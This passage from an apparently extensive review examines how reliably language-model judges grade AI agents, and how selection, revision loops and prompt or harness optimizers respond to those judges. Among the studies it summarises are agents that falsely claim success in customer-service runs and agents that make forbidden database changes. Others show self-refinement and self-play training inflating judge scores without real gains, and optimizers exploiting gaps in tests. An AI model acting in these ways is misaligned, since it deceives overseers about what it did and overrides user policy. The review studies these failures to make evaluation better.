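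*CriticGen* (2026) isolates the effect of written reasons more directly, but during training. It trains a small model to score an answer, explain the score, suggest a change and rewrite the answer. The full version improved 73.5% of answers. That share fell to 60.5% when the training data left out reasons, and to 61.6% when it left out suggestions. A version trained only to rewrite improved 62.4%, so reasons and suggestions seem to help only when the model learns both.

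Two experiments with optimizers included a condition with scores alone. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the program that controls what a text classifier reads and remembers. The correct labels were known, so the experiment used no judge. The agent had access to the earlier programs and their scores in every condition.

| Information added | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
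|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full records of the runs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries added almost nothing, while the full records raised median accuracy by about 15 points. Lee, Nair and colleagues suggest that summaries leave out details needed to trace a failure to its cause. A judge's rationale is also a short account of a long run, so it may have the same weakness. A rationale that cites exact steps should lose less of this detail.

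*EMHO* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect for an agent on navigation tasks. The optimizer reached 63.3 when given only the current program and its score, 66.7 when also given records of the runs, 70.0 with a history of earlier changes and their scores instead, and 76.7 with both. These scores come from the tasks used for the search and would fit a set of 30 tasks, in which case the largest difference is four tasks.

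Some optimizers, such as GEPA, rely on written feedback. It is safer for the shop to give the developer or optimizer the numbered transcript along with the rationale. The rationale can refer to step 6, and the transcript shows what information the agent had when it issued the refund.

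## Tests on agent runs whose true result is known

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests on short answers, where the judge can see everything it has to grade. Agent runs are harder to judge. The information needed to grade one criterion may be scattered across dozens of tool calls, and in one benchmark described below, the coding runs average 49,400 tokens. The agent's own report may also be false, and the judge usually can't open the database to check it.

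Researchers can test a judge on agent runs if they know the true result of each run. They can establish that result by comparing the final database with a correct one, planting a fault in a good run, or having people label runs against fixed criteria.

### Credit for work the agent didn't do

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied failed runs in which the agent claimed success. The runs came from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and involved airline, retail and telecom customers. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of those, the agent claimed in its last message that it had completed an action, but the benchmark's record contradicted the claim.

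Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to tell these false successes from real ones. Advani measured their performance with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a random false success a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Sonnet scored 0.58 with the agent's last message included and 0.64 without it, the best result in any setup. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full task specification, so a lack of information about the task doesn't explain the poor results.

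Among failed runs, the judges also gave higher failure scores to those that admitted failure than to those that claimed success. An optimizer guided by such a judge could lower the failure scores just by making the agent stop admitting failures.

A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached 0.83 on new tasks. If people reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. But about half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The classifier also needs labeled runs from the same kind of business, since its score fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse.

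Advani's second test, on the AppWorld benchmark, is less informative. It used only failed runs and measured whether judges could separate those where the agent falsely claimed success from those where it admitted failure. A perfect judge would mark every run in both groups as failed, so the best AUROC of 0.54 doesn't show that the judges missed failures.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, found unsupported credit in the scores of their own benchmark, which has 233 tasks. Fixed rules flagged suspicious scores, such as credit for an empty output. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, then compared each flagged score with the run's record and final files. It found 143 unsupported scores, which fell into five patterns:

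- Deadlock loops, in which the agent got stuck (86).
- Rubric leakage, apparently credit based on the rubric's own text instead of the agent's work (26).
- Pseudo-tool calls, which looked like tool use but ran nothing (20).
- Unstable output (7).
- Credit for runs that had timed out (4).

Models running on the researchers' own hardware produced 124 of the 143 cases, including all the deadlock loops. The total doesn't give the judge's error rate, because the second model reviewed only flagged scores and could make mistakes too. The audit also checked only for undeserved credit, so it couldn't find good runs that the judge had scored too low.

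### Forbidden changes to a database

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared four graders on the same 2,160 runs. The agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, handled 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, with three trials of each task under four sets of safeguards. The graders were:

1. The benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the required actions with a correct solution.
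2. A GPT-4.1-mini judge that read the transcript, including tool calls, and passed or failed the whole run.
3. The same judge with the company's policy added to its prompt.
4. A rule that checked whether the task called for a database change and whether one happened. It used no language model.

When the judge without the policy graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 runs that the benchmark passed.

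The judge's a and b, as defined earlier, were 0.985 and 0.077, which gives a Youden's J of about 0.06. If those rates stayed constant, a 10-point rise in the agent's true success rate would raise the judge's pass rate by only 0.6 points.

Two people labeled 120 runs, without seeing any grader's verdict, to find out which grader was right. They recorded whether the agent handled the task correctly, followed the policy and made the right decision about changing data. In 11 runs, the agent made a forbidden change, such as canceling a reservation when the policy required it to refuse. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy.

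The main experiment had shortened long transcripts, so Im repeated the test with complete ones and added two stronger judges:

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about data caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
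| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes partly by definition. Im counted a change as forbidden only if the benchmark expected no change, which is what the rule checks. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule caught fewer than half of them. In most of those it missed, the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. In the shop, the rule would catch a refund to a customer who should have been refused, but not a refund of the wrong amount. Someone would also have to specify in advance which tasks should end in a refund.

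GPT-5.6 Sol was the best judge without the policy. With the policy, it caught almost every wrong decision but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. Overall, it became worse at separating good runs from bad ones. If we take the last two columns as rough measures of b and 1 − a, its J fell from 0.44 to 0.23.

### Mistakes in the reference

Some of the disagreement with the judge could come from errors in the benchmark. Im weighted the 120 human-labeled runs to represent all 2,160 and found that the benchmark matched people's verdicts on task correctness 81.8% of the time. It failed about 20% of the runs that people considered correct and passed about 16% of those they considered incorrect. But the judge still passed about 92% of the runs that people considered incorrect, so the benchmark's errors don't explain the judge's leniency.

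Comparing final databases also misses cases where the agent breaks a rule but the data ends up correct, as when the shop's agent pays before asking. Im cites a study of tau2-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke policy even though the final state was correct. Advani cites another in which 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench violated procedures, though language models did some of that study's grading.

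Human labels can be wrong as well. In Im's study, Im and a colleague labelled the runs with a kappa of 0.69 on task correctness, 0.48 on decisions about data and 0.31 on policy compliance, even after discussing the criteria for policy. They settled the remaining disagreements together. On policy compliance, none of the four original graders matched the final labels better than a rule that called every run compliant, so the judges' results on that question are hard to interpret.

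### Low scores on workflows and planted faults

Judges did poorly on two other benchmarks, but the scoring methods affect the figures. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,808 workflows in which an agent had to plan a series of tool calls. A program compared each plan with a correct one and scored the choice of tools, their parameters, their order and how much of the request they covered. Six judges gave each aspect a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. "Alignment" measures how close these scores were to the program's, so a judge that gives 0.5 when the program gives 1 still earns half credit.

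On the hardest requests, without access to the correct plan, all six judges, whatever their size, reached an alignment of roughly 77% to 82% for most agents, though individual results across all agents ranged from 69% to 85%. Verma and colleagues describe the narrower range as a ceiling that more capable judges can't exceed.

The prompt may be partly responsible, because it set full marks as the default. A judge that always gave full marks would have an alignment equal to the agent's average score without detecting any errors. Changing the default to half marks raised alignment by at most 1 point for the three strongest agents, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. The ceiling therefore depends partly on the prompt, at least when the agents make many mistakes.

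In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made 472 pairs, each containing a research agent's original work and a version with one small fault planted in the reasoning, tool use or final report. The judge scored each version separately and was correct only if it gave the original a higher score. The best overall results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports.

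Ties counted as misses, so these figures aren't comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning faults, probably because it gave both versions the same score. A small fault in a long run may not change a broad quality score, but then a team can't use that score to find such faults.

The models were much more accurate when they judged individual steps or passages instead of the whole run. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But some faults, such as a report drifting away from its topic, were easier to detect in the whole run.

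### High agreement on specific criteria

Judges do much better when they check one clear criterion at a time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench, which contains 2,458 checks of agents' work, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on coding runs. Each check asks whether the work meets one criterion. Two groups of people labeled every check, then resolved their disagreements.

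Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a and b, within each category of criteria and then averaged the categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on coding runs. Human graders scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding runs, but the comparison favors them because their verdicts helped determine the final labels. GPT-5.4's score corresponds to a J of about 0.79, compared with 0.06 for Im's main judge.

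The judges' remaining mistakes were mainly accepting partial evidence as enough and adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. In one example, the criterion required a coding assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to share a secret key but revealed the hidden rule behind its refusal. The judge passed it because it had protected the key.

Three of the best judges made mostly different mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding runs, which suggests that a panel of different models could help. Peng and colleagues tested voting by asking the same model repeatedly and found that most of the improvement came within three to five votes. On coding runs, every judge they tried did worse when given four or five criteria in one call, often by more than 10 points.

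*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an agent as the judge. The judge inspects the record of a run and the files the tested agent left behind. Two experts split the draft criteria into single yes-or-no questions with explicit conditions for passing.

A judge's small error rates on single criteria add up when a run must meet every criterion. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of the shop's four criteria, and its errors are independent, it will get all four verdicts right on only 81% of runs. At 90% accuracy per criterion, this falls to 66%. The agents in SkillForgeBench passed 70% to 86% of individual criteria but met every criterion on only 13% to 41% of tasks, so the final scores depend heavily on the judge getting each verdict right.

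### Why the results differ so much

Part of the gap arises because partial-credit alignment, balanced accuracy and the share of faults detected measure different things. Four other explanations are plausible, and researchers have tested some better than others.

Two studies partly tested whether judges do better with specific criteria. In one of Verma and colleagues' experiments, with the correct plan available, asking a judge to score four named aspects instead of giving a free-form assessment raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With another judge and agent, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. In Wang and colleagues' planted-fault tests, scoring separate aspects helped all four judges detect faults in reports but had mixed effects on reasoning faults. Neither study compared one verdict on a whole run with narrow yes-or-no questions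 about the same run, which is the main difference between Im's test and RuVerBench.

**Access to evidence (tested, with mixed results).** Adding the policy or the full transcript barely changed GPT-4.1-mini's performance in Im's study. The tool calls already showed the forbidden changes, so the judge didn't need the database to find them. Missing evidence can still cause errors. Im also had GPT-4.1-mini review database changes before the agent made them, giving it only the first 800 characters of each tool result. In one run, the order's status appeared at character 950, and GPT-4.1-mini rejected a valid change five times.

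Showing a judge the correct answer doesn't always help either. Verma and colleagues found that seeing the correct plan improved QwQ-32B's alignment but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9 points on average. On hard requests handled by one agent, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% whether it saw the correct plan or one from a different task. Gemini seems to have reacted more to the presence of a plan than to its content. The same problem could affect grading notes, which describe what a correct result must contain for each task. The shop should check on labeled runs that its judge uses such notes properly.

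**Judge strength (tested).** On RuVerBench's research reports, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6%, barely above chance, while the best judge scored 94.7%. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol caught far more wrong decisions than GPT-4.1-mini. But Sol's results with the policy show that a stronger model isn't enough by itself.

The effect of case selection on judges' results is mostly untested. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were vague or impossible to verify, which made judging easier. Wang and colleagues kept their planted faults small, which made them harder to detect. Verma and colleagues tested difficulty more directly by making requests less clear without changing the correct plan. Moving from medium to hard requests lowered alignment by about 5 to 7 points, even when the judges could see the plan.

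The mix of tasks in a test can also hide a serious weakness in a judge. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of Im's airline runs but only 0.8% of the retail runs. A judge that misses every forbidden change could therefore look reliable on the retail tasks but fail badly on the airline tasks.

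## Experiments that let the judge select and revise answers

Teams also use a judge's scores to choose or improve individual answers. In best-of-n selection, an agent makes n attempts at the same task, the judge scores them, and the team delivers the highest-scoring one. In a revision loop, the agent uses the judge's score and comments to rewrite its answer.

Selecting and revising answers both require the judge to rank similar attempts at the same task. A judge can agree well with people on average and still rank these attempts poorly, because much of the agreement may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones.

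### Choosing among four answers

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, each with a reference score from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored each answer separately, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves:

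recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best answer − quality of random pick)

In Landesberg's example, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick has an average quality of 0.74, so always picking the best would gain about 0.16. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and recovery is 0%. If the best two share the top score, the choice between them is random, the average quality is 0.80 and recovery is 37%. If the judge picks the 0.70 answer, recovery is −27%.

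A second, harder prompt might have answers of quality 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27. If the judge gives 80 to every answer to the first prompt and 40 to every answer to the second, its scores correlate with quality at 0.96 across the eight answers, but recovery is 0% on both prompts.

GPT-5 had a milder form of this problem. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, partly because it used only about 20 different values. Recovery was 21%. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 32% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

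Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

A strong judge can therefore be useful for selection, although the reference scores are only a proxy for quality. Rescaling a weak judge's scores doesn't help with selection, because it leaves their order unchanged. Rescaling raised the five judges' overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost the same. The pass-rate corrections described earlier can also improve an estimate of the average, but they can't show which of four runs is best.

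Including obviously bad answers in the test makes a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at ranking the original four. The shop would similarly overrate its judge if it tested it on transcripts from a broken early version of the agent.

### Reducing ties

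A judge is less likely to declare a tie when it compares two answers directly than when it scores each one separately. Landesberg found that, for GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%.

This setting is easier than choosing among four answers because the judge makes only one comparison, and in 500 of the pairs, one answer is normal and the other deliberately bad. In a stricter test, the judge compared every pair among four answers. Recovery was lower than with separate scores, at 12% instead of 26% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 69% instead of 80% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 80% is too far above its 21% in the main test for the two figures to be comparable.

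*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes ties differently. It uses G-Eval's probability-weighted average, but on a 20-level scale, and also averages over three criteria and several readings. In one example, a judge compared a correct and an incorrect rewrite of a database query. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct one in 12 of 100 readings and gave both the same score in the other 88. Breaking those ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. With averaged scores on the 20-level scale, it made 77 correct choices and 23 wrong ones.

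The method also improved selection among whole agent runs:

| Benchmark | Average single run | Judge's pick | Perfect selection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (command-line tasks) | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is about three tasks out of 89. On SWE-Bench Verified, the candidates came from three models, and the best of them solved 76.8% by itself. Selection therefore gained only 1.4 points over using that model alone.

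The choice of judge can matter more than the number of attempts. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) simulated selection on 14 tasks, where a single agent run succeeded 22.9% of the time. When judges chose from ten runs, the best judge's choices succeeded 45.5% of the time, while GPT-5.2's did slightly worse than a single run.

### A loop that rewrites tables

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested selection and revision together. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted a picture of a table into HTML. The same model, acting as judge, then compared the HTML with the picture, gave it a score from 0 to 100 and listed errors. The model used this feedback to rewrite the table, and the process repeated until there were eight versions.

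Kim ran the loop on 476 tables from company reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from varied documents (OmniDocBench). A program counted the edits needed to turn each version into a reference table and converted the count to an accuracy score, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither the judge nor the writer had access to the reference or the score.

On FinTabNet, average accuracy fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last. On OmniDocBench, the average barely changed, but there were large changes to individual tables. About 26% of them got worse and 21% got better. The table below gives the average change in accuracy from the first version for different ways of choosing among the eight versions.

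| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Judge's favorite, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Judge's favorite, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Most accurate | +0.019 | +0.026 |

The loop produced better versions, but the judge didn't reliably identify them. On FinTabNet, always keeping the first version worked better than using any judge Kim tried, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Picking the version the judge scored highest, and the earliest one in a tie, recovered 24% of the possible gain over a random choice on FinTabNet and 19% on OmniDocBench, close to Landesberg's 21%. The FinTabNet figure may overstate the judge's contribution, because versions there tended to get worse over time, so picking the earliest of several tied versions would help even if the scores carried no information.

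The judge gave both versions the same score in 49% of differing pairs on FinTabNet and 38% on OmniDocBench. Ties weren't the only problem, because GPT-5.4 tied much less often but chose no better. Direct comparison also failed, with the more accurate version winning only 48% to 49% of comparisons between different versions.

A more cautious rule, which replaced the current version only if the new one scored much higher, had mixed results. With a required lead of 20 points, accuracy on OmniDocBench rose by 0.012, but Kim chose that margin after comparing the results of several. On FinTabNet, the same margin lowered accuracy slightly, and requiring a lead of 60 points or more ruled out every revision.

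### Why the tables got worse

Part of the decline occurred because the judge and the reference followed different conventions. In one FinTabNet table, the first version put a section label in an ordinary cell, as the reference did. The judge marked this as an error, and the writer turned the label into a heading across the full width of the table, which lowered the accuracy score. In an audit of 48 of the judge's complaints, 28 contradicted the reference. Some readers might prefer the judge's layout, but Kim didn't ask people to rate the tables.

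On 99 FinTabNet tables, Kim replaced the judge's comments with a general request to improve the table. Average accuracy fell by 0.012 both with and without the comments, so they were not the main cause of the decline. Unconstrained rewriting was enough to lower accuracy, because each new version could break something that was already right.

The comments still led the writer to make changes more often, and they helped 35 of the 99 tables and hurt 30. The average decline also varied between runs. When Kim later repeated the loop on all 476 tables without comments, starting from the same first versions, accuracy fell by only 0.003.

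The evidence on severe losses, meaning drops of more than 0.10, is stronger. In that later run, 17 of the 476 tables had severe losses. An instruction to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly showed a mistake reduced the number to 4, but it didn't raise average accuracy. The instruction may not work alongside a judge's comments. In a smaller test of it on 99 tables, there was 1 severe loss without comments and 12 with them.

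Revision helped most when the first version was poor. On 100 tables, the loop raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 0.09 from 0.57, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 0.06 from 0.86. A team without reference answers can't easily tell whether revision will raise or lower accuracy.

### Self-revision and rising scores

In Kim's loop, the judge often failed to detect changes in quality. In other loops, the judge's scores rise while quality stays the same or falls. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early example using 23 college application essays. One model was both author and judge through five rounds of revision, and three people rated each version using the same rubric.

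With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but human ratings also improved in the later rounds.

A second GPT-3.5 judge, which read each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores that stayed close to the human ratings. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the author and the original judge were given different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The models are old, but a team can still easily have a judge with no access to the revision history grade the final version.

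### Training a model against its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used self-play, in which a model learns from its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each school mathematics question and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure the results on 1,319 test questions.

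| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 72% | 94% |
| True accuracy | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers passed | 65% | 91% |
| Youden's J | 0.31 | 0.06 |

In the terms used earlier, training lowered b until the judge's verdicts carried almost no information. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy didn't grow. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from the training method.

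Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, so its accuracy was low from the start and it had many wrong answers to make convincing. The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason, it got 84% right and the gap was only 9 points. Inflation appeared in three of five repeats with a Gemma model, so it isn't inevitable.

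The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in training. Llama 3.1 8B passed 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after it, while Gemma 3 12B passed 76% before and 92% after. When all three judges, including the original one, had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. Training against all three made the problem worse, because the model learned to satisfy them all at once.

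Best-of-n selection produced a similar gap without any training. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then acted as judge to choose one. Choosing from 16 programs instead of taking a single one raised the share that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 points.

In mathematics, the judge still passed 72% of wrong answers when instructed to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A similar approach also helped GPT-4 in the MT-Bench tests.

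The method requires a judge that can solve the task and an answer that is easy to compare. On the programming problems, it reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The shop could have its judge work out the correct refund from the order and the policy before reading the transcript, but the judge couldn't work out in advance which apology sounds more sincere.

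### Selection with outside checks

Selection works better when the evidence comes from outside the agent's account of its work. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking among several models. One turns the task into a list of requirements without seeing the agent's work. Others propose checks, run them on the files and programs the agent left, and review the results. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict, and a check that couldn't run never counts as a pass.

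Sun and colleagues tested this on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five recorded runs each. Their system chose a successful run on 80 tasks. Kwok and colleagues' method, using the same model and only the transcripts, did so on 74, and perfect selection would have done so on 86. The difference between the two methods may be somewhat smaller in practice, because a task counted as solved if any run tied for first place was successful. Kwok and colleagues' best reported setup, which used another model, solved about 78.

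The checks also helped agents while they were still working, by returning failed checks and counterexamples:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without checks | Solved with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

Across the three benchmarks, agents gained 30 tasks and lost 9 with the checks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But each agent ran only once per task, and the checks made runs about ten times slower. Some of the gain may come from the extra time and attempts, as it did in Trace2Eval.

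Outside checks can be wrong or incomplete too. Sun and colleagues' system missed two tasks because it read a requirement too literally, and two more because it couldn't run the necessary software. The benchmark's tests also had a fault. They had passed a program for a matrix calculation, but the system tried 4,083 inputs and found one on which the program gave a wrong result.

An agent that keeps optimizing against such tests can exploit their gaps. An earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), examined agents that repeatedly optimized code using measurements from running it. The measured score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench, which covers code for graphics chips, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithms.

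Kim limits the negative findings to table recognition without a reference and excludes tasks with verifiable answers, such as code with unit tests. The results on code optimization suggest that this exception should be narrower. Selection is safest when a check uses evidence the agent can't write into its answer and covers what the team wants. The shop can check the refund amount and the order of events against its database and logs, but not whether the agent explained the refund clearly. Before letting a judge choose between replies on that criterion, the shop should have people rank several replies to the same customer and measure the judge's recovery.

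## Experiments with optimizers that rewrite the agent

Choosing the best of several replies helps one customer at a time. An optimizer changes the agent's instructions or code, so a good or bad change affects every later task.

Most of the experiments below scored the agent with mechanical checks instead of a judge, so they show how an optimizer can go wrong even when nearly every score is correct.

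### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimizer that later studies often use as a point of comparison and that companies such as DoorDash have adopted. It changes only the agent's prompts and leaves the model and the surrounding code alone. The team splits its tasks into a feedback set, which the rewriting model can read, and a validation set, which only supplies scores. GEPA then repeats five steps:

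1. Pick an existing version of the agent and one of its prompts. An agent that makes several kinds of model call has a prompt for each, and GEPA takes them in turn.
2. Run that version on a small batch from the feedback set (three tasks in the paper's experiments). Record the transcript, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message or a failed criterion.
3. Give all of this to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
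4. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score is higher.
5. Run a version that passes on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget of runs is used up, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the validation set.

Step 4 takes little compute but lets many useless changes through. If the old and new versions each succeed on 70% of trials, the new one has a 33% chance of scoring higher on three tasks by luck. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) add in *AdaGEPA* that a rewrite can fix the errors in its batch but break something that already worked. They tried filling the whole batch with tasks that the current prompt handled badly or that the search had neglected. This improved early versions, but the advantage often faded by the end of the search. Replacing at most one of the three tasks with such a task worked better, and raised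 average validation scores on six benchmarks.

GEPA differs most from simpler optimizers in how it picks a version in step 1. Suppose the shop has three versions of its agent and three validation tasks, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Version | Cracked kettle | Return after 30 days | Two open orders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

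An optimizer that always rewrites the version with the best average would keep rewriting A. GEPA instead picks at random among the versions that have the top score on at least one task, with probability proportional to the number of tasks they lead. It therefore rewrites B two-thirds of the time, C one-third of the time, and never A. B's prompt probably contains useful guidance on damaged goods, and C's on refusing late returns. A rewrite of B that also handled late returns as well as C does would average 0.93, which small repairs to A might never reach. If the budget ran out now, GEPA would still return A, because it makes its final choice by average score.

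Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's rule with the model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks. It raised the mean score from 48.8 to 61.3, while always rewriting the version with the best average raised it to 54.9.

### GEPA's results and the source of its feedback

The main experiments covered six benchmarks, and the final scores come from tasks that were not used in the search. The table gives the average across all six. MIPROv2 is an earlier prompt optimizer that also adds worked examples. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights.

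| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark and GEPA about 3,900 on average. GEPA's gains were uneven across benchmarks. HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, accounted for 35% of its total gain with Qwen3 8B and 42% with GPT-4.1 mini. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, GEPA gained only 2 points with Qwen3 8B and 5 with GPT-4.1 mini. GRPO did better than GEPA on the AIME mathematics problems.

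Nearly all the feedback came from mechanical checks. On HotpotQA and on HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, a program listed the relevant documents the system had not yet found. On IFBench, it listed which instructions the answer had followed and which it had broken. The likely exception is PUPA, a privacy benchmark. Its feedback consists of one score for leaked personal information and another for the quality of the reply, and grading free text usually takes a judge. The results therefore provide little evidence of what GEPA does when it can exploit a judge's mistakes.

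### Rewriting code as well as prompts

An agent's harness is the program around its model, including the prompts, the tools, the memory and the code that decides what happens next. Meta-Harness can change all of these. Lee, Nair and colleagues used it to have a coding agent rewrite a text classifier's harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that the resulting harness was more accurate than several existing methods and put less text into the model's prompt.

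An optimizer that can edit the agent's code has more ways to improve the agent, but also more ways to break it. *HERO* (2026), which adapts Meta-Harness to four programming benchmarks, generates three candidates per round and keeps the original harness if none of them scores higher. The next experiment had no such fallback.

### Does a second round of optimization help?

A team that runs an optimizer once will probably run it again when new kinds of failure appear. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested repeated optimization in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and an agent running on GPT-5.5. In phase 1, each optimizer had 200 runs to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested each resulting agent on those 12 tasks and the 10 new ones. In phase 2, each optimizer had another 200 runs and could use all 22 tasks.

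| Agent | Phase 1, 12 tasks | Before phase 2, all 22 tasks | After phase 2, all 22 tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% (15/24) | 56.8% (25/44) | 56.8% (25/44) | 58.7% |
| GEPA | 70.8% (17/24) | 54.5% (24/44) | 72.7% (32/44) | 66.0% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.7% (16/24) | 68.2% (30/44) | 59.1% (26/44) | 64.6% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% (19/24) | 72.7% (32/44) | 77.3% (34/44) | 76.4% |

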